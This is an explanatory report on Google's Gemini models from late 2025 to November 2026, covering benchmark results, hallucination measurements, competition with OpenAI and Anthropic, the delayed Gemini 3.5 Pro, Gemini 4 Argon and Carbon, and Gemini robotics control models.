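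In November, Google made the Gemini app's "task mode", which had cost $19.99, free in six countries (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini's $19.99 task mode goes free in 6 countries*). Gemini can now shop and manage a user's day without a subscription (Bonggolto, 2026, *Google just made its best Gemini agent free*). In the United States, it can also pay by card and, in all but five states, call businesses. Rijo asks whether websites will let the agent complete its tasks, since a shop can block automated visitors no matter how well the model can use its site.

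## Did Gemini 3 make Google the leader in late 2025?

Gemini 3 Pro put Google ahead for about three weeks, from its release on 18 November 2025 until OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. It had the best scores on most tests of reasoning, science, mathematics and vision, some by wide margins. It never clearly led at repairing software, where Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 moved ahead within a week. ChatGPT also still had more users than the Gemini app. Google regained first place on one index in February 2026 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. According to Reuters' *Inside The Google Executive Moves That Led To its Big AI Reshuffle* (2026), Gemini "briefly overtook competitors" in November 2025, before new models from Anthropic and OpenAI left Google trying to catch up again.

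### The launch scores

Google compared Gemini 3 Pro with its own previous model and with OpenAI's and Anthropic's main models that week. The table shows some of Google DeepMind's published results. MathArena Apex consists of very hard competition problems, ScreenSpot-Pro tests whether a model can find things on a computer screen, and SimpleQA Verified consists of short factual questions.

| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
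|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 37.5% | 21.6% | 26.5% | 13.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% | 4.9% | 17.6% | 13.6% |
| GPQA Diamond | 91.9% | 86.4% | 88.1% | 83.4% |
| MathArena Apex | 23.4% | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 72.7% | 11.4% | 3.5% | 36.2% |
| SimpleQA Verified | 72.1% | 54.5% | 34.9% | 29.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.2% | 59.6% | 76.3% | 77.2% |

Kellogg's (2025) transcription of the model card, *Gemini 3 model card leaked*, has the same figures for Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI-2. Three months later, Google repeated both scores, and the one for SWE-bench Verified, in its model card for 3.1 Pro. But Gemini 3 Pro's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work in a command-line window, changed from 54.2% to 56.9%, so a difference of two or three points on that test means little.

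Google also reported higher scores with Deep Think, at 41.0% on Humanity's Last Exam and 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2. Deep Think could run code during the ARC-AGI-2 test, which may account for part of the gain. Only safety testers could use it on launch day, but Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu promised that subscribers to the most expensive plan would get it in the following weeks.

Gemini 3 Pro took first place on LMArena with a rating of 1501. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been at the top for more than six months, so Google was extending its lead on that leaderboard.

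The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* pointed out that Gemini 3 Pro came first on 19 of the 20 benchmarks Google listed. It came third on SWE-bench Verified, but only one point separated the three models, which is effectively a tie on a test of 500 tasks. Some of its wins were also by less than a point. It beat Sonnet 4.5 by 0.7 points on τ²-bench, a test of customer service with tools, and GPT-5.1 by 0.8 points on multilingual questions.

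The choice of rivals also made one of Gemini's leads look larger. Epoch AI's *Gemini 3 Pro* lists a score of 32% on Humanity's Last Exam for a model that OpenAI released in October 2025. Against that model, Gemini's lead was about six points instead of eleven. The October model scored 18% on ARC-AGI-2, so Gemini's lead on that test hardly changes.

### What outside testers found

Two research firms that combine results from many tests into one score ranked Gemini 3 Pro first. Google had given one of them access before the release. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3 Pro* (2025) called it the first Google model to lead its Intelligence Index, three points above GPT-5.1. The model came first on five of the index's ten tests, including Humanity's Last Exam, where Artificial Analysis measured 37%, almost the same as Google's figure. It came second on two tests of agents.

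Epoch AI ranked Gemini 3 Pro first of the 147 models it was tracking at the time. On SWE-bench Verified, it lists 73% for Gemini 3 Pro and 71% for Sonnet 4.5. Google's table has them in the opposite order, but the gap is small in both. Epoch AI also lists each model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for software tasks that the model completes about half the time. The time horizon was 3 hours 44 minutes for Gemini 3 Pro, 2 hours 2 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 and 39 minutes for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

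Tests based on paid work were less favourable to Gemini 3 Pro. On GDPval, which covers tasks from 44 occupations, Epoch AI lists 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 43% for Sonnet 4.5. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of freelance projects, Gemini scored 1% and Sonnet 2%. These gaps are small, but someone who wanted a model for office work in November 2025 had no clear reason to switch to Google's.

Gemini 3 Pro cost $2 per million input tokens and $12 per million output tokens, or $4 and $18 for prompts over 200,000 tokens. Artificial Analysis paid 12% more to run its tests on Gemini 3 Pro than on 2.5 Pro, even though the new model used fewer tokens.

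### Coding and Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, six days after Gemini 3 Pro. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* called it the best model in the world for coding, agents and computer use. Outlook Business' *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 4.5, to Challenge ChatGPT & Gemini* reported that Opus 4.5 was the first model to score above 80% on SWE-bench Verified, with 80.9%. OpenAI's specialized coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had 77.9%. Opus 4.5 solved about 24 more of the test's 500 problems than Gemini 3 Pro did, although each company ran the test with its own software.

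*Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro boast best-in-class multimodal reasoning* says Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and ARC-AGI-2 for about a week, until Opus 4.5 appeared. This is wrong for SWE-bench Verified, where Google's own table listed two rivals with higher scores.

Gemini was better at other kinds of programming. On LiveCodeBench Pro, which gives models chess-style ratings based on contest problems, it scored 2,439, compared with 2,243 for GPT-5.1 and 1,418 for Sonnet 4.5. Artificial Analysis also averages three coding tests, which cover contest problems, scientific programming and command-line work. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 62 and Opus 4.5 averaged 60, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*. But Opus 4.5 had the highest score of any model on the command-line test, at 44% (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

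Opus 4.5 was probably the better choice for a company that wanted an agent to fix bugs in its software. But at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, it cost about twice as much as Gemini 3.

### How the most accurate model got a hallucination rate of 88%

Gemini 3 Pro answered factual questions correctly more often than any other model Artificial Analysis had tested, but when it didn't have the right answer, it nearly always gave a wrong one instead of declining to answer. The model card mentions hallucinations only as a general limitation of such models and gives no rate.

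The evidence comes from a benchmark introduced the same month in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. The models can't search the web and are told to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than being wrong.

One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" counts as no attempt. If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of correct, partly correct, incorrect and unattempted questions, the three main measures are

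$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{c}{c+p+i+a}$$

$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{i}{p+i+a}$$

$$\text{Omniscience Index}=100\cdot\frac{c-i}{c+p+i+a}$$

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right, so an 88% rate does not mean that 88% of Gemini's answers were false. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrong on the last would have an accuracy of 99% and a hallucination rate of 100%.

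Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy was 54%, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. Opus 4.5 had an accuracy of 43% and a hallucination rate of 58%.

| Per 1,000 questions | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 540 | 430 |
| Incorrect | about 405 | about 331 |
| Partly correct or declined | about 55 | about 239 |
| Hallucination rate | 88% | 58% |
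| Omniscience Index | 13 | 10 |

Excluding partly correct answers, about 43% of the answers each model gave were wrong, so an answer from Gemini was no less reliable than one from Opus on this test. But Opus declined to answer far more often, and a user who is told "I don't know" can look the fact up.

Gemini came first on the index because a wrong answer costs exactly as much as a right one earns. With a heavier penalty the order changes. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good, the two models are equal when

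$$540-405k=430-331k$$

which gives *k* ≈ 1.5. For a quiz, Gemini was the better model. For drug doses, where an error can do far more harm than a correct answer does good, Opus was better, though neither was good enough to use without checking.

Jackson and colleagues selected questions that were hard for the best models, so errors are much more common on this benchmark than in everyday use, and web search would prevent many of them. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported that only four of 40 models scored above zero, the score a model would get by declining every question.

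Artificial Analysis had found that accuracy on this test rises with a model's size, and suggested that Gemini 3 Pro might be much larger than its competitors. Google has not published the model's parameter count.

### OpenAI's "code red"

On 1 December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. *Four key questions about OpenAI vs Google* (Oreskovic, 2025) says this is the highest of the company's three alert levels. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) reported that Altman called for a "surge" to improve ChatGPT and delayed other work, including advertising and AI agents. Google had declared its own code red over ChatGPT three years earlier.

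The memo shows that OpenAI took Gemini seriously, but the company had used the same alert before. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, described the alert as a way to focus staff on one goal, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says* (2025).

OpenAI still had the larger audience. *Sam Altman declares 'Code Red' as Google's Gemini surges* (Goldman, 2025) reported 800 million weekly users for ChatGPT and 650 million monthly users for Gemini. Those figures understate the gap, because a monthly count includes people who open the app only once a month, most of whom a weekly count would miss.

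Gemini gained 200 million users in three months, according to Edwards (2025) in *OpenAI CEO declares “code red” as Gemini gains 200 million users*. But it had reached 650 million users by October, before Gemini 3 came out, so the new model can't explain that growth.

### GPT-5.2

In the memo, Altman also promised to release a new reasoning model the following week and wrote that it beat Gemini 3 in OpenAI's internal tests. According to Willison, OpenAI released that model, GPT-5.2, on 11 December. OpenAI must have nearly finished it when Altman wrote the memo, which is consistent with its executives' denial that they had rushed it.

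GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro and 45.1% for Deep Think. On SWE-bench Verified, it scored 80.0% to Gemini's 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 lands to top Google's Gemini 3 in the AI benchmark game*. The two were nearly tied on GPQA Diamond, at 92.4% and 91.9%. Gemini kept its lead on Humanity's Last Exam, where GPT-5.2 scored 34.5%.

Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 tied at 73 points on the Artificial Analysis index, ahead of Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 at 70, according to AIgazine's *Google's Gemini 3 hits 73 points, shares top AI ranking*. The tie ended Google's sole lead after just over three weeks. Artificial Analysis then replaced some of the index's older knowledge tests with harder business tasks. GPT-5.2 came first on the new test of professional work, and Opus 4.5 came second.

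### Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro

Google released Gemini 3 Flash, the faster and cheaper version, in December 2025. Its main gain was in factual knowledge, where it nearly matched the larger model. In a March 2026 ranking, Artificial Analysis gave it an accuracy of 54% on the factual test, compared with 56% for 3 Pro. It was also slightly more likely than 3 Pro to give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported a hallucination rate of 91%.

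Gemini 3.1 Pro followed on 19 February 2026 at the same price as 3 Pro. The table compares its scores with those of 3 Pro and with the best rival scores in Google DeepMind's model card. BrowseComp tests finding information on the web, APEX-Agents consists of long professional tasks, and SWE-bench Pro is a more varied set of software problems. GDPval-AA, Artificial Analysis's test of professional work, produces ratings rather than percentages.

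| Test | Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, no tools | 37.5% | 44.4% | Claude Opus 4.6, 40.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 31.1% | 77.1% | Claude Opus 4.6, 68.8% |
| BrowseComp | 59.2% | 85.9% | Claude Opus 4.6, 84.0% |
| APEX-Agents | 18.4% | 33.5% | Claude Opus 4.6, 29.8% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 81.0% | 80.5% | GPT-5.2, 79.5% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 76.2% | 80.6% | Claude Opus 4.6, 80.8% |
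| SWE-bench Pro | 43.3% | 54.2% | GPT-5.3-Codex, 56.8% |
| GDPval-AA | 1195 | 1317 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 1633 |

On GDPval-AA, Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 122 points but was still 316 points behind Sonnet 4.6. If these ratings work like those in chess, judges would prefer Sonnet's work about 86% of the time. Gemini had improved most at abstract puzzles and searching the web, and much less at the office tasks businesses pay for.

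The gains were also uneven across tasks. The score on ARC-AGI-2 more than doubled in three months, while the score for questions about images fell by half a point and recall at a million tokens stayed at 26.3%. Google (2026) disclosed under European rules that it built both 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash on 3 Pro. Most of the improvement probably came from further training in reasoning rather than from a new base model.

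The new model also hallucinated much less than 3 Pro. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* puts its hallucination rate at about 50%, 38 points lower than 3 Pro's. Its accuracy was nearly unchanged at 55%. These rates work out to about 225 wrong answers per 1,000 questions instead of 405, almost entirely because the model more often declined to answer or gave a partly correct answer.

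Claude Opus 4.6 took first place on the Artificial Analysis index in February, but Gemini 3.1 Pro regained it later that month, scoring 57 points to Claude's 53 and costing less than half as much to test. Google also updated Deep Think that month, and its *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reported scores of 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2 and 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, by the blogger thezvi, includes an argument that such results should take into account how much computation the model used.

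By November 2026, the best scores Epoch AI listed were 95% on ARC-AGI-2, 55% on Humanity's Last Exam and 83% on SWE-bench Verified. By then, Gemini 3 Pro ranked 55th of 240 models.

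## Why did Google fall behind in 2026, and did Gemini 4 close the gap?

Google fell behind in 2026 mainly because its models were weak at coding, which it had neglected while defending its search business against ChatGPT. It promised a new flagship, Gemini 3.5 Pro, for June but never released it. Between February and the end of September, its only new general models came from the small, cheap Flash tier. Gemini 4 Carbon brought Google level with OpenAI and Anthropic in October. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so October's scores don't show who leads now.

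### The flagship that never appeared

Google announced the Gemini 3.5 series at its developer conference on 19 May 2026 and released 3.5 Flash the same day. In its launch post, Google said it was already using 3.5 Pro internally and would release it "next month", according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Delays Gemini 3.5 Pro Over Coding Issues*.

The Flash model made the larger Pro model harder to justify. Flash scored 76.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, compared with 70.3% for 3.1 Pro, Google's previous best. The blog post *Gemini 3.5 Pro* reports that Flash scored 57.9% on a test of financial analysis, compared with 43.0% for 3.1 Pro. Customers will pay more for a Pro model only if it is clearly better than the current Flash model. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that Google discarded candidates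 for 3.5 Pro because they did not improve enough over Flash.

According to a July Bloomberg report cited in 凤凰网科技's *编程能力不达标，谷歌推迟发布旗舰大模型Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), Google changed Gemini 3.5 Pro's training data in late June to improve its coding, but the results were disappointing. The model then missed another release date in mid-July. It also appeared on LMArena for 30 minutes, during which one user had time for a single drawing test, according to IT之家's *消息称谷歌已搁置发布Gemini 3.5 Pro AI模型* (2026).

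On 21 July, Google released three smaller models (Axios, *Google releases series of new cheaper Gemini models*, 2026) instead of 3.5 Pro, which it said was in testing. In early September, Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon", as Shao noted.

In August, the research firm SemiAnalysis suggested that Google might have shelved 3.5 Pro and might start promoting Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. According to 鲍's *追求“跑分”但“实测”平平，谷歌“新旗舰”Gemini 4被内部员工质疑*, Bloomberg reported on 30 September that Google had dropped the model because it missed internal targets. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, but Google's move to a new generation without a 3.5 Pro also suggests that it dropped the model. The mistake was probably expensive, since Mandeep Singh, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, estimates that a single training run for a frontier model can cost up to $400 million, before salaries.

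### Four Flash models in 106 days

While 3.5 Pro stalled, the Flash models improved quickly. The table shows their scores on DeepSWE, which tests whether a coding agent can turn a short request into a working change to existing software. The figures for the first two models come from InternetUA's *Google знову відклала Gemini 3.5 Pro* (2026), which cites Google, and the rest come from Shao.

| Model | Release in 2026 | DeepSWE | Price per million output tokens |
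|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 Flash | 19 May | 37% | $9.00 |
| 3.6 Flash | 21 July | 49% | $7.50 |
| 3.7 Flash | August | not listed | $3.75 |
| 3.8 Flash | 2 September | about 74% | $3.75 (introductory) |

The last score comes from version 1.1 of the test. If Google used an earlier version for the first two models, part of the jump may be due to the change of version.

Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded about 74% of the time on DeepSWE, as did Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at its highest effort setting. Gemini cost $2.36 per attempted task and Opus cost $11.84, which works out to roughly $3.20 and $16 per solved task. Gemini used more output tokens and took more steps, but it cost less overall because its tokens were much cheaper.

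But this persistence made 3.8 Flash more expensive to use. Artificial Analysis found that it cost about 40% more per task than 3.7 Flash, although Google charged the same per token. The newer model wrote 30% more output and took more turns, and an agent usually has to process its history again at every turn.

3.8 Flash scored well on coding but ranked tenth overall on the Artificial Analysis index in early September. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis co-founder Micah Hill-Smith had placed 3.6 Flash, then Google's strongest release, behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories, according to *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026). That would make Google sixth or seventh among AI developers. SemiAnalysis, using the same index, put it eighth.

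Customers were also divided over Gemini 3.5 Flash. The design company Figma praised its balance of speed and quality, while the education platform Platzi found it slower and more expensive than earlier versions, according to Business Report's *Bureaucracy, technology setbacks delay rollout of Google’s Gemini 3.5 Pro*. In July, no Gemini model was among the ten most used on OpenRouter, which gives programmers access to many companies' models, according to Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026).

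Google had technical reasons to make faster progress with small models. People at the company told The Wall Street Journal that changing a Flash model takes less computation, so several research teams can try different ideas at the same time. Each experiment on Pro uses more of a limited supply of chips.

Google also had commercial reasons to favor a small model, which can serve more demand with the same chips. It was short of computing power, and its API processed about 22 billion tokens a minute in the second quarter, up from 16 billion in the first.

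### Why coding held Google back

People who have explained the delay mostly cite coding. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google had not prioritized it. A DeepMind employee who worked on training told Axios that the company had neglected coding agents as it rushed to defend search. Two people told Reuters that, as of August, the new flagship still trailed its rivals in internal tests in areas such as coding (The Business Times, *Race to regain AI model supremacy*, 2026).

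All of these people spoke anonymously, but a Google spokesperson also acknowledged to Nolan that the company needed to improve its coding and agents. Public tests showed the same weakness. Gemini 3 Pro led on reasoning and science in November 2025 but never clearly led at repairing software.

One of Nolan's engineers dates the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with its search traffic and with beating OpenAI at chat. That was understandable, since search is Google's main source of profit. But coding agents became useful to far more people than just programmers. Anthropic's Cowork, for example, uses the same technology as its coding tool, Claude Code, to organize files and draft documents for office workers.

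A lead in coding may also help a company stay ahead. Raj Gajwani, a former Google executive now at the startup OpenArt AI, argued in The Star's *Google’s internal politics leave it playing catch-up on AI coding* (2026) that success at coding one year supplies the data for better models the next. Better coding models can also write the software and run the experiments used to develop their successors. Google co-founder Sergey Brin made a version of this argument to employees.

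Citing security, Google barred most of its staff from using the best tools, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, unless they could show a business need. Three former employees told Bloomberg that some DeepMind teams, including people working on Gemini, used Claude Code anyway.

Other explanations concern Google's size. According to Android Authority's account of Bloomberg's July report, teams in Google Cloud, DeepMind, Android and elsewhere were building separate coding tools, several layers of stakeholders took part in each release, and employees competed for computing power. Google also has to fit a new model into products such as Search, Maps and YouTube. Slow approvals could delay a finished model, but they can't explain why new training data failed to improve its coding. Scattered effort and a shortage of chips might partly explain the coding problem.

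Google was also discussing 3.5 Pro's capabilities and industry safety standards with the US government. Its spokesperson called the talks productive.

Half a dozen current and former employees told Axios that low morale had contributed to the delays. Google disputed this, saying it was losing a smaller share of its AI staff than a year earlier and that more than 90% of people it offered AI jobs accepted. Overall rates can obscure the loss of a few important people, such as Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's technical leaders, who left for OpenAI in June. In August, Fortune reported that Demis Hassabis was handing daily control of DeepMind to Koray Kavukcuoglu.

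The timing suggests that departures were not the original cause. Google had neglected coding since 2025, and Shazeer left the month 3.5 Pro was due. Some employees told Nolan that people were leaving partly out of frustration at being behind. The departures may well have made it harder to catch up.

### The coding strike team

By April 2026, Google had set up a "strike team" to improve Gemini's coding. Sebastian Borgeaud, who had previously run Gemini's pre-training, led the team, according to The Decoder's *Google builds elite team to close the coding gap with Anthropic*, which cites The Information. The team worked on long tasks, such as writing a new program from scratch, in which a model has to read many files and work out what the user wants.

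Brin and Kavukcuoglu took part directly. In a memo, Brin urged DeepMind to turn its models into "primary developers" of code. Reuters reported that around the same time, as Anthropic was previewing its powerful Claude Mythos model, Brin told hundreds of employees at a meeting to move faster.

The team's plan included training models on Google's private code. Google's engineers work with a lot of software that public models weren't trained on, so a model trained on it should be more useful to them. Google can't release such a model because it might reveal trade secrets, but it can use the model to help build public ones, according to Capital Brief and heise's *Google forms "Strike Team" to improve its coding AI models*.

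Google was also trying to combine its competing projects. Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) reported in April that the company wanted to unite some of its coding efforts. By July, Google was consolidating its tools under Antigravity, according to Business Report.

With 3.8 Flash, Google claimed progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help improve their successors. In its announcement, Google credited long-running loops of AI agents that "recursively evaluate and refine the underlying models". Earlier in the year, it had described similar loops only for agents that built and played a game, and for training a robotics model.

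Kavukcuoglu has since attributed Gemini's recovery to recursive self-improvement, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了* (2026). Self-improvement may have helped, but so may months of extra staff time and computing power for coding. These causes are hard to separate because a model that codes better is also more useful for research.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google presented Argon on 30 September as a model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense" (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon*). Partners in the Fairwind Program got it first. The program is open to governments, national cyber authorities, operators of critical infrastructure and organizations that maintain widely used software. Google had already used the program for a cybersecurity version of 3.8 Flash. It widened access to Argon on 13 October, starting with paying subscribers.

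Argon's most unusual feature is its output limit of a million tokens. This could be useful for rewriting a large program or translating a series of books in one go, although Google's earlier models became less reliable as their context filled up.

Argon's introductory price was $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, with both due to double after 30 November. A reply of the maximum length cost $10 at first and $20 at the later rate. An ordinary job with 100,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens cost 30 cents on Argon at the introductory price and about 11 cents on 3.8 Flash. People familiar with Argon told Bloomberg that it is very large, and large models are usually expensive to run.

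Google published a table of 19 benchmark results comparing Argon with OpenAI's Astra and Anthropic's Opus and Fable. Argon came first on 13, tied on one and lost on five, according to The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026), an article on a site that describes itself as machine-run. Google measured Argon's score itself in ten of the rows.

Argon's results differed across two independent rankings. The Stochastic Parrot found that it led the Vals Index by 1.9 points over a model that Google had left off its chart. But on the Artificial Analysis index in October, it was eight points behind Claude Opus 5.5. Both results can be right because each index combines different tests. A customer who looked only at Google's table would have expected Argon to lead almost everywhere.

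### Doubts inside Google

Some people at Google thought that the benchmark results overstated Argon's abilities. People with direct knowledge of the work told Bloomberg that the model did well on standard tests but less well in employees' real work, and that it struggled with some coding tasks, according to 凤凰网科技's *谷歌终于推出旗舰AI模型 但实战性能却遭员工质疑* (2026). One of these people cited front-end design, which covers how an app or website looks and responds to users.

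Two people familiar with the model suggested that it suffered from "benchmaxxing", in which developers concentrate on test scores at the expense of usefulness. This could plausibly show up in front-end design. A program can check whether a button works much more easily than whether a page is pleasant to use, so a model can pass every automatic test and still produce an ugly website. Edwin Chen, the founder of the AI company Surge AI, compared such scores to a parent boasting about a child's result in the SAT, the American college admission test.

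Schoon (2026), in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, also reported that Google stood by the model. The company called the claims about coding inaccurate and referred Bloomberg to remarks Kavukcuoglu had made at a conference the week before, when he said he was confident that Google was at the frontier. His remarks were general, predated the report and did not address front-end design. A Google employee familiar with the model's development replied more directly, telling Bloomberg that the company had tested the model rigorously and that it did not do badly on messy, real coding tasks.

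Staff also disagreed about how Argon compared with its rivals. Some believed that Fable and Astra were improving faster than Gemini and would stay ahead in certain areas even when Gemini 4 was at its best. Others thought that Google had caught up. The employee who defended the model's coding said it was widely seen within the company as a frontier model.

The critics and this defender were all anonymous, and Bloomberg's report includes no test results to show who was right. Argon's weak result on the Artificial Analysis index fits the critics' account better than Google's table does, but the index covers much more than coding. Even critics saw strengths in the model. One praised its work with images and video, such as extracting information from a recording, and considered it competitive in cybersecurity.

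### Carbon and the position in December

Carbon was a much clearer success than Argon. It came first on the Artificial Analysis index, one point ahead of Opus 5.5. That is close to a tie, but two months earlier Google had been about seventh. According to DeepTech, SemiAnalysis had declared in August that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier laboratory, a judgement that was out of date by October.

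Google did not release Carbon to the public until 10 November, and that same month OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2. Carbon's narrow lead was over older models, so it may already be gone. Google's previous lead, with Gemini 3 Pro, lasted about three weeks.

Losing the lead hurts Google less than it would hurt its rivals. Hill-Smith told Nolan that having the best model is almost a matter of survival for OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Google could do very well without it because it also owns the chips, the cloud service and the products in which people use AI. Google's cloud revenue grew by 82% in the quarter when 3.5 Pro failed to appear, although heavy spending on AI made its free cash flow negative. By the end of September, the Gemini app and the AI mode in Google Search together had more than a billion users.

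## How are Gemini models used to control robots?

Google uses two kinds of Gemini model to control a robot. A planning model breaks a request into steps and checks whether each one worked, and a faster action model turns camera images and a short instruction into movements. In November 2026, Google reported that a humanoid robot running both models had picked car parts at Mercedes-Benz plants with 96% success. Google did not disclose how many attempts the robot made or how fast it worked. General language models from OpenAI and Anthropic can now control robots too, and in some tests they beat models built to control robots.

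### From words to movements

The action model is a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into robot movements. It starts as a model that can already recognize a sock in a photograph and explain what socks are for. Developers then adapt it to output numbers instead of words, such as the angle each joint should move to and how far the gripper should close. One simple method is to divide a joint's range into 256 positions and treat each position as a token. An elbow that bends through 150 degrees can then move in steps of about 0.6 degrees.

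To train the model, developers need recordings of robots performing tasks. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household robot tests explains that a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control, and developers train a model on the recordings. A common form of this training works like pre-training, except that the model learns to predict the person's next movement instead of the next token in a text, using the instruction, camera images and joint readings.

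A robot trained this way copies people, so it has trouble with situations that never came up in the recordings. If nobody dropped a shirt, the model has no example of picking one up from the floor. Small errors can also add up, because a hand that is slightly off course produces camera images slightly unlike those in the recordings, which makes the next movement more likely to be wrong. Starting from Gemini should help with new objects and rooms, since the model can recognize a jug even if that kind of jug wasn't in the demonstrations.

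### Why Google uses two models

A robot needs new commands many times a second. Two arms, each with six joints and a gripper, take 14 numbers per update, so at 50 updates a second the model must supply 700 numbers a second. A large model that reasons at length first is far too slow for that. Developers often have the model that controls the robot produce a short sequence of movements at a time, and leave the longer reasoning to a separate model.

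Google's planning models are called Gemini Robotics-ER, for "embodied reasoning". *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5* (Byrne and Xia, 2025) describes the planner as specializing in understanding space, planning tasks and estimating progress. The planner can search the web or call an action model the way a software agent calls a tool.

Experiments at Anthropic support this division of labour. Language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but they completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a previously trained controller.

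The planner also has to be fast enough. Hansen and Xu (2026) write in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that robots have to time their decisions to the speed of the physical world. For example, a robot filling a glass has to stop pouring before the water reaches the rim.

### Sorting laundry, from request to movement

Briefly's *Google DeepMind unveils its first "thinking" robotics AI* describes how the 2025 models would sort a pile of laundry into whites and colours. The instructions and thoughts quoted below are invented to fill in the example.

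1. The planning model receives the request and pictures of the pile. It can look something up on the web if it needs more information.
2. It writes a list of steps in ordinary language, such as "Put the white shirt in the left basket".
3. The action model receives one step and the current camera images. It first reasons in words about how to do it, perhaps "The collar is on top, so I'll grip it there".
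4. It puts out movements for the arms and hands, and uses new images to correct them as the shirt moves.
5. The planning model checks whether the shirt is in the basket. It then sends the next step or has the robot try again.

Step 5 matters as much as the movement. If the planner wrongly detects the shirt in the basket, the robot moves on and leaves the shirt on the floor. Google has worked on this step in each recent planning model.

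### From table tops to whole bodies

| Date | Release | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Gemini Robotics, Gemini Robotics-ER | First action and planning models |
| June 2025 | Gemini Robotics On-Device | Runs on the robot without a network connection |
| September 2025 | Gemini Robotics 1.5, ER 1.5 | Reasons in words before moving and learns from different robot bodies |
| April 2026 | ER 1.6 | Better at counting and judging success, and can read gauges |
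| July 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2, ER 2, On-Device 2 | Controls a whole humanoid and coordinates several robots |
| November 2026 | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | More dexterous, faster and safer near people |

Google has shared its planning models much more widely than its action models. Any developer could use ER 1.5 through the API, but Google gave the matching action model only to selected partners (Google DeepMind, 2025). Google released the 2026 generations the same way, so outsiders have had little chance to test the models that move the robot.

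*Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6* (Graesser and Xu, 2026) announced the April update, which came partly from work with the robot maker Boston Dynamics, a customer for such models. According to the announcement, as quoted by Human Progress, Boston Dynamics helped Google discover the need for robots that can read pressure gauges. A robot with this ability can walk around a factory and check equipment that has no digital connection.

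The biggest change came in July, when a new model could control a humanoid's whole body. Earlier models had controlled only the upper body, for tasks at a table. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reported that the new model could make the humanoid Apollo 2 walk to a table, pick up a watering can, carry it to some shelves and put it in a green bin at the bottom. The model could also tie knots and seal a plastic bag using a five-fingered hand that moves in 22 independent ways. Parada acknowledged that the robots still needed to move faster. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* noted that, by Google's own figures, they were slow and clumsy at the most delicate tasks.

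### Moving skills to another robot

A demonstration recorded on one robot is of limited use on another. If the second robot has longer arms, the same joint angles put its hand in a different place. Its cameras may also be at a different height above the table. Without a way to share skills between robots, developers would have to collect new demonstrations for each one.

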